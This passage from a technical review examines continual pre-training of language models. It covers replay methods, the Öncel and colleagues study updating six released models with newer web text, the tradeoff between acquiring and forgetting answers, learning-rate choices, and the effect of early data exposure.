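Results differed on Wikipedia pages within the crawl data, where the test counts every token. On earlier months, the score was 0.014 with the autoregressive schedule alone and −0.001 with one-half replay added. Li and colleagues suggest that the loss on whole pages may partly reflect changes in formatting. Some of the forgetting on old crawls may therefore matter little in practice, and an updated model that matches a retrained one on those crawls doesn't necessarily know the same facts.

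### Little improvement on fixed tasks

Li and colleagues also tested the larger model on 22 fixed tasks, with either no examples or a few in the prompt. The table gives average scores, where higher is better. The continual runs used 440 billion tokens.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| After the first crawl only | 48.5 |
| No replay, autoregressive schedule | 48.8 |
| EWC | 49.0 |
| One-half replay, autoregressive schedule | 49.3 |
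| 1/t replay | 49.4 |
| No replay | 49.6 |
| Distillation | 49.6 |
| First crawl, then all later months together | 49.9 |
| One-half replay | 50.1 |
| Retrained in July 2024 | 50.6 |

The best continual run gained 1.6 points over the first checkpoint, although the updates contained three times as many tokens as the initial training. The combination that matched the retrained series on old crawls gained only 0.8. Repeated runs without replay had a standard deviation of 0.3, so many differences between methods could be due to chance.

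As in Yoon and colleagues' experiments, some of the gain may come from extra training rather than new data. The tasks also stay the same over time, so scores probably depend more on general ability than on recent knowledge.

The July 2024 model scored highest with half as many training tokens as the continual runs. Li and colleagues suggest that it benefited from free access to all the data or that the other models were still biased towards their first crawl. A model trained on all the later months together, which removed the effect of their order, still scored 0.7 points below the retrained one. The starting checkpoint is therefore plausibly part of the problem, though the gap is small for a comparison of single runs.

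The autoregressive schedule lowered the fixed-task score by 0.8 points both without replay and with one-half replay. Its low learning rates helped the model retain what it had learned from old crawls but may have limited its improvement in general.

No continual method beat retraining on every test. Li and colleagues kept the same tokenizer throughout the stream, and they don't know whether updating it as language changes would help.

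### Choosing replay by what the model has forgotten

Since different subjects need different amounts of replay, Li and colleagues suggest adjusting the share of old text during training. They also propose adding dates to documents and replaying only the most useful parts of old text. Atreya and colleagues later scheduled individual examples for review, but still used a fixed cap on the share of old text.

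Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Replay on Demand*, let old and new text compete for places in each batch. Before each update, their method draws twice as many examples as it needs, half of them old and half new, and trains on those with the highest scores. With $\ell$ the loss on an example $x$, the scores are

$$\begin{aligned}\text{new text: }&\ell_{\text{current}}(x)-\ell_{\text{specialist}}(x),\\ \text{old text: }&\ell_{\text{current}}(x)-\ell_{\text{original}}(x).\end{aligned}$$

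The specialist is a copy of the model already trained on the new data, so the first score estimates how much the current model still has to learn. The second score measures how much the model has forgotten since the update began.

If the current model's loss on a new legal passage is 2.4 and the specialist's is 2.0, the passage scores 0.4. An old mathematics page whose loss has risen from 1.4 to 1.9 scores 0.5, while an old sports page whose loss is still 2.2 scores 0. If the batch has room for two examples, it includes the legal passage and the mathematics page. At the start of training, every old page scores 0, so replay increases only as the model forgets.

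Thede and colleagues tested the method by adapting existing models to legal or German text. On legal text, a 12-billion-parameter Nemotron model trained with the method learned the new material as well as one trained with 10% fixed replay. Its loss on general text rose by 0.071, compared with 0.125 for fixed replay.

In the German test, the adaptive method's replay share was not set in advance and came to 24% of training. The method replayed a category of text more often the more the model forgot it without replay (correlation 0.88). For each additional 0.10 of forgetting without replay, a category showed about 0.08 more forgetting with replay fixed at 32% and 0.04 more with the adaptive method.

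The advantage was smaller on task scores for Qwen3.5 models. Their original training data is unavailable, so Thede and colleagues replayed Nemotron's data instead. The method can miss some forgetting when the replayed text differs from the model's original training data.

It also uses more compute than fixed replay for the same number of training tokens. If a backward pass takes twice as much compute as a forward pass, scoring two candidates for every example in the batch adds about two thirds to the compute for each step. Training the specialist takes more compute still.

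On a stream like TiC-LM's, the method would need a new specialist for each of the 113 updates. It would also need a different way to measure forgetting. Comparing the model's loss on old text with the previous checkpoint's loss would miss anything forgotten in earlier updates, and the first checkpoint is a poor reference for later crawls because it never trained on them. A developer could instead record the loss on a sample of each crawl just after the model trains on it, and use those values as the reference in later updates.

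## Updating six released language models past their knowledge cutoff

Li and colleagues trained their own models, so they could replay old data and retrain from scratch for comparison. Developers who start from a released model often can't do either, because its original training data is secret. In September 2026, Öncel and colleagues tested how well such a developer could update a model by training it only on newer web pages.

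The six updated models came from the OLMo 2, Llama and Gemma families. The new text came from FineWeb-Edu, a set of web pages that an automatic classifier has scored from 0 to 5 for educational value. Each model was trained only on pages crawled after its knowledge cutoff, which is August 2024 for Gemma and December 2023 for the others. The main training set had 6 billion tokens from pages scoring at least 4, and a larger one had 40 billion from pages scoring at least 3.5.

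The updates were cheap. Six billion tokens is about 0.15% of what OLMo 2 7B saw in its original pre-training.

The main test was Daily Oracle, a set of forecasting questions that Dai and colleagues generate from news articles. Each question concerns an event that was new on the day its article appeared. Öncel and colleagues used true/false and four-option questions about events from January 2020 to June 2025, and split them at each model's knowledge cutoff. The table shows how much scores changed.

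| Model | Original tokens per parameter | Events after the cutoff | Events before the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 555 | +0.09 | +0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,870 | +0.02 | 0.00 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 2,000 | +0.07 | +0.04 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 2,740 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2,800 | +0.04 | +0.02 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 7,260 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

The average gain was 0.043 on later events and 0.027 on earlier ones. Öncel and colleagues count five of the six models as improving on both, although Llama 3.1 8B's change on earlier events rounds to zero. Scores varied by about 0.015 when they repeated a run, so the smallest changes could be due to chance.

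The scores are Macro-F1, which penalises a model for favouring one answer. For each possible answer, F1 combines precision (how often the model is right when it gives that answer) with recall (how often it gives that answer when it should):

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}.$$

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each possible answer. If half the statements in a test are true, a model that always answers "true" has 50% accuracy. Its F1 is 0.67 for "true" and 0 for "false", so its Macro-F1 is 0.33.

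A model can therefore raise its Macro-F1 just by giving less one-sided answers. On true/false questions about later events, Gemma's Macro-F1 rose from 0.49 to 0.60, but its accuracy rose only from 56% to 60%. Across the six models, accuracy on later events improved by two to three percentage points.

### How much of the gain was new knowledge?

Öncel and colleagues also wrote questions about events described in pages published after their last training crawl, so the models couldn't have read about those events. Scores still rose for five of the six models, by an average of 0.028 across all six. The researchers conclude that the models had gained more current knowledge and better reasoning about recent events.

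In another experiment, they updated Llama 3.2 3B three times, with six months of web text each time. These are its scores:

| Events from | Original model | After text from early 2024 | After late 2024 | After early 2025 | One update on all the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–2023 | 0.536 | 0.552 | 0.550 | 0.535 | 0.538 |
| Early 2024 | 0.482 | 0.506 | 0.512 | 0.503 | 0.509 |
| Late 2024 | 0.505 | 0.535 | 0.538 | 0.545 | 0.554 |
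| Early 2025 | 0.507 | 0.566 | 0.576 | 0.589 | 0.591 |

After training only on text from early 2024, the model improved by 0.059 on events from early 2025. It had achieved about 70% of its final gain on those events before seeing any text from that period. It improved by only 0.024 on events from early 2024. Much of the gain must therefore come from something other than reading about the events in the questions. The model may have learned useful background or become better at answering questions of this kind.

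A second update on the same amount of FineWeb-Edu text from before the cutoff would help separate these explanations. If it raised the scores just as much, the gain would not be due to the text being new.

The three updates caused almost no lasting damage. The score on 2020–2023 was the same at the end as at the start, and the final model nearly matched the one trained on all the text at once. But three rounds are too few to show the gradual forgetting that Li and colleagues found over 113 monthly updates without replay.

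### Answers gained and lost

Öncel and colleagues also compared individual answers. They define acquisition as the share of questions that a model got wrong before the update and right afterwards, and forgetting as the share that it got right before and wrong afterwards. The change in accuracy is the difference between the two:

$$\text{net gain}=\text{acquisition}-\text{forgetting}.$$

OLMo 2 7B's accuracy on true/false questions about events before the cutoff rose from 62% to 69%. Öncel and colleagues report that the models that learned most changed 9–16% of their answers to these questions from right to wrong.

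They say only Llama 3.2 1B had a net loss on these questions, but their accuracy table also shows a slight loss for Llama 3.1 8B, from 74% to 73%, at the learning rate that matches its reported gains.

Across 191 pairs of results from different models and settings, acquisition and forgetting rose together, with a correlation of 0.68. The best-fitting line was

$$\text{forgetting}=0.60\times\text{acquisition}+0.025.$$

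Each extra answer gained thus came with about 0.6 of an answer lost. The average loss per answer gained is higher because of the constant term. A model on the line that gains 10 answers per 100 questions loses 8.5, and one that gains 20 loses 14.5. A model on the line needs to gain more than 6.25 answers per 100 questions for a net gain. If OLMo 2 7B had been on the line, its net gain of 7 would have meant about 24 answers gained and 17 lost.

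Öncel and colleagues suggest that a model stores facts in overlapping patterns of weights, so adding new facts disturbs old ones. Guessing could produce the same results, because a model that doesn't know an answer may guess right before the update and wrong afterwards, or the reverse. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, propose a correction for guessing.

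They assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among $k$ options. For every $k-1$ wrong guesses there should then be one lucky one, so a model with accuracy $a$ gets $(1-a)/(k-1)$ of the questions right by luck. If its accuracy after training is $b$ and the new guesses are independent of the old ones, the share of answers that change from right to wrong by chance is

$$\frac{(1-a)(1-b)}{k-1}.$$

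The same share changes from wrong to right. For OLMo 2 7B's true/false answers, this share is $0.38\times0.31=0.12$, or 12 questions per 100 in each direction. Subtracting 12 from each of the estimates above would leave about 12 answers gained and 5 lost, so the net gain would still be 7.

The correction probably removes too much here. A lightly updated model is likely to repeat many of its old guesses, so the two sets aren't independent. Still, the figure of 0.6 probably overstates how much knowledge the models lost. Chance would also help explain why fewer answers changed on the four-option questions, where lucky guesses are rarer.

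### General ability

Öncel and colleagues also compared the updated and original models on 13 general tasks, including science questions, reading comprehension and arithmetic. Each updated model's average score was within 0.01 of the original's. The 90% confidence interval for the change ran from −0.001 to +0.007, so any average loss was very small.

Scores on some individual tasks changed more. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, OLMo 2 7B fell from 64% to 58% and OLMo 2 1B from 57% to 50%. Öncel and colleagues say no model lost more than two points on any other task, but their table shows OLMo 2 7B dropping from 92% to 88% on basic arithmetic. Gains on other tasks, such as yes/no reading comprehension, offset these losses in the average.

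Gemma couldn't have lost much on some tasks. It started at 26% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and at 24% on CommonsenseQA, where guessing gives 20%.

Harmon and colleagues found low to moderate forgetting in Qwen2.5 models that developers had specialised in code or mathematics, with more forgetting in the mathematics models. Some of the apparent forgetting occurred because the models followed instructions less well. For instance, a coding model might answer a question about US presidents and then continue with code, which made its answer hard to identify.

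### Do repeated pages act as replay?

The main objection to these results is that new crawls contain many old pages. The models may have kept their earlier knowledge because the new text repeated it.

Öncel and colleagues accept that the overlap acts as a form of replay. They defend the test as realistic because the training data of most language models is secret, so nobody can remove everything a model has already seen, and because earlier research found that removing duplicates across all crawls made the remaining data worse. They conclude that catastrophic forgetting occurs when old and new data don't overlap, and isn't a general result of continual pre-training.

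These points explain why the repeated pages were kept, but they don't show what would happen without those pages. The first point also doesn't apply to the two OLMo 2 models, whose training data is public.

The second point relies on *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), which tested a different kind of removal. Its researchers started with the newest crawl and worked backwards, deleting near-copies of pages they had already kept. This removed up to 90% of the oldest crawls. In a 2013 crawl, the remaining text produced a worse model than the removed text did. The remaining text also contained more advertisements and lists of keywords.

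An update would need the opposite procedure, which keeps the old crawls intact and removes any pages from the new crawls that the old ones already contain. The remaining pages might be of good quality, especially after FineWeb-Edu's filter. Removing duplicates can also help. *Primus* (2025) continued training Llama 3.1 8B on 0.23 billion tokens of cybersecurity text, and the model did significantly better on security questions when the text had no duplicates.

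It is also unclear how much text the crawls repeat. *June 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Vaughan, Burchell and Çelikkanat, 2025) reports that 713 million of that crawl's 2.38 billion pages, or 30%, came from new addresses. The share was about 23% in the June 2026 crawl, by Common Crawl's (2026) figures. Yet Common Crawl's statistics show almost no exact copies shared between monthly crawls. A changed date or advertisement is enough to make two copies differ, and FineWeb's search for near-copies found far more repetition.

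Even a little repetition of old data could reduce forgetting. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* reports that mixing in 1% of the original data was enough to prevent forgetting, and the same share of replay helped a lot in Ibrahim and colleagues' English update. But overlap between snapshots can't always be enough, because Li and colleagues' models also trained on successive Common Crawl snapshots and still forgot old crawls.

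Researchers could directly test whether repeated pages reduce forgetting, even without knowing a model's training data. Common Crawl distinguishes addresses it has visited before from new ones, so they could train one copy of the model on pages from new addresses and another on an equal amount of text from revisited ones. If the first copy forgot much more, the repeated pages probably reduced forgetting in the second. The test would be imperfect because a new address can carry a copy of an old article.

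### Choosing the learning rate

Öncel and colleagues tried several learning rates for most models. The gains they report appear to come from the rates that scored best on the same Daily Oracle questions used to measure those gains. Choosing the best of several runs this way tends to exaggerate the result, because the top score may be partly due to chance. They advise developers to tune the learning rate on separate questions.

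Searching for the best learning rate probably doesn't explain most of the improvement. OLMo 2 7B gained the most, and the results list only one learning rate for it. Three Qwen3 models also improved by 0.03 to 0.05 on later events without such a search, though Öncel and colleagues had to guess those models' cutoff. The smaller average gain of 0.028 on events after the last training crawl may be a better guide to what a developer should expect.

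The recommended learning rate for teaching models new facts is about 0.00003, but it comes from a detailed test of Gemma alone. OLMo 2 1B originally averaged 0.45 on the news questions. Its average rose to 0.50 after training at a rate of 0.000001, but fell to 0.44 at a rate near the recommended value. Llama 3.2 1B also did worse as the rate increased. A developer who follows the recommendation could easily damage a model that needs much smaller updates.

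They also conclude that general ability benefits from a rate about ten times higher than the best one for facts. At 0.0003, Gemma's average on the 13 tasks rose from 46% to 52%, while its news score fell to about the original level. Nearly all of this rise came from three tasks:

| Task | Original Gemma (%) | Updated at 0.0003 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no reading questions) | 38 | 62 |
| SciQ (science) | 43 | 86 |
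| ARC-Easy (school science) | 46 | 64 |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 54 | 49 |
| Basic arithmetic | 55 | 47 |

The two BoolQ scores add up to 100%, as they would if Gemma had switched from always giving one answer to always giving the other. The change on SciQ is also suspiciously large for a short update, and may mean that Gemma learned to handle the format. The drops on HellaSwag and arithmetic suggest that the high rate damaged some abilities.

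### More data and low-rank updates

Training on 40 billion tokens instead of 6 billion made little difference to Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma, and raised OLMo 2 1B's average news score from 0.50 to 0.52. Seven passes over the smaller set also barely helped Gemma. Öncel and colleagues conclude that data quality matters more than quantity.

Their experiment supports only part of this conclusion. Adding lower-scoring pages brought little benefit, but they didn't compare 6 billion high-scoring tokens with 6 billion lower-scoring ones. Scores for the two models whose progress they tracked levelled off within the first third of training, so even the smaller set was larger than necessary. FineWeb-Edu's filter also changes the subject matter, favouring education, history and politics over business, entertainment and travel. A developer who needs current business knowledge might get more from the pages it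 removes.

LoRA updates worked about as well as updating all the weights when the rank, which sets the size of the added matrices, was high enough. On events after the cutoff, Llama 3.2 3B originally scored 0.484. It scored 0.540 with all weights updated, 0.534 with LoRA at rank 256, and 0.525 with LoRA at rank 128. LoRA saved memory but no time, because each step still runs through the whole network.

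### After instruction and preference tuning

Developers usually train a base model further before release. Instruction tuning teaches it to respond to requests using example answers, and preference tuning trains it to favour the better of two answers. To test whether the update would last through this training, Öncel and colleagues gave the original and updated models the same tuning. The table shows accuracy in percent on events after the cutoff. Llama's updated scores are for the higher of the two learning rates they tried.

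| Model and tuning | Four options, original | Four options, updated | True/false, original | True/false, updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B, instruction | 44 | 46 | 52 | 57 |
| OLMo 2 7B, instruction and preference | 45 | 46 | 52 | 59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction | 38 | 47 | 53 | 55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction and preference | 41 | 48 | 56 | 54 |

The updated models kept an advantage in every comparison except Llama on true/false questions after preference tuning. A developer could therefore update the base model and then repeat the usual tuning.

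The updated Llama's nine-point lead on four-option questions after instruction tuning is surprising, because the update had raised its score by only two points before tuning. Most of the lead can't come from newly learned facts. The update may have made tuning less harmful to the model, or made the model better at producing answers in the required form, since the tuned models had to write their answers out.

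### Why some models learned more

Öncel and colleagues think the models that gained least were closer to saturation, meaning they had already trained on so much text for their size that they could absorb little more. The rank correlation between original tokens per parameter and overall gain was −0.63. With only six models, this isn't statistically significant ($p\approx0.16$), and Llama 3.1 8B doesn't fit the pattern. It had fewer tokens per parameter than four of the other models but gained less than three of them did.

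The idea has some independent support. In *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) found that as pre-training continues, models draw on a narrower range of their internal memory and become worse at learning and retaining new facts. Making the inactive parts of memory more active improved both learning and retention. Springer and colleagues' work on overtraining likewise suggests that longer pre-training can make a model more fragile.

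One-sided answering may also partly explain why some models gained more than others. On true/false questions about later events, the original Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 1B had nearly equal accuracy and Macro-F1, so they had little bias to correct, and they gained least. The other four models had Macro-F1 scores 0.04 to 0.07 below their accuracy. One-sided answering can't explain everything, because OLMo 2 7B also had the largest gain in accuracy.

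The models also differ in the kinds of text they were first trained on, which token counts don't measure. *Mix Early, Forget Less* (ICLR 2026) reports that models kept a skill better through later training when relevant text made up a few percent of pre-training than when that text was introduced only after pre-training.

In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea in three stages. They pre-trained models with 135 million parameters on about 10 billion tokens of web text, trained them on music text until they stopped improving, and then fine-tuned them on chemistry. Some models had already seen part of the music text during pre-training. Before the chemistry stage, all the models predicted music text about equally well. Afterwards, the models that had seen more music text during pre-training had forgotten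 less of it.

Early exposure also helped when every model saw each piece of music text exactly once. Saving all of it for the second stage gave the best results right after that stage, but moving some of it into pre-training gave better results after the chemistry stage. Models with one billion parameters showed a similar benefit in a broader set of tests.

Feng and colleagues explain this with a simple two-layer linear network, which learns strong features first and may never learn weak ones. Suppose a feature is useful only for music and has strength $\beta$ in music text. If music makes up a share $\alpha$ of pre-training, the feature's effective strength is $\alpha\beta$. With $\beta=10$ and a learning threshold of 0.2, the network does not learn the feature at a 1% share (effective strength 0.1) but does at a 3% share (0.3).

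Chemistry text doesn't use the music feature, so training on chemistry leaves it intact. A network that never learned the feature has to adapt to music by changing features that chemistry also uses, and chemistry training then overwrites those changes. In this model, a feature that is absent after pre-training can never appear later, which is too strict an assumption for real networks.

If the same effect applies to facts, two models with equal tokens per parameter could lose different amounts during an update, depending on what their original data covered. Comparing Öncel and colleagues' six models can't separate the effect of tokens per parameter from that of data coverage, because the model families differ in both. Training models of one size on the same number of tokens from different mixtures would separate them.

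Developers can't protect future news by exposing a model to it early in training, so facts learned in one update may be especially vulnerable to the next. In the three-round test of Llama 3.2 3B, the score on early 2024 was 0.506 just after the model trained on that period and 0.503 after the last update, so any such loss was too small to detect.
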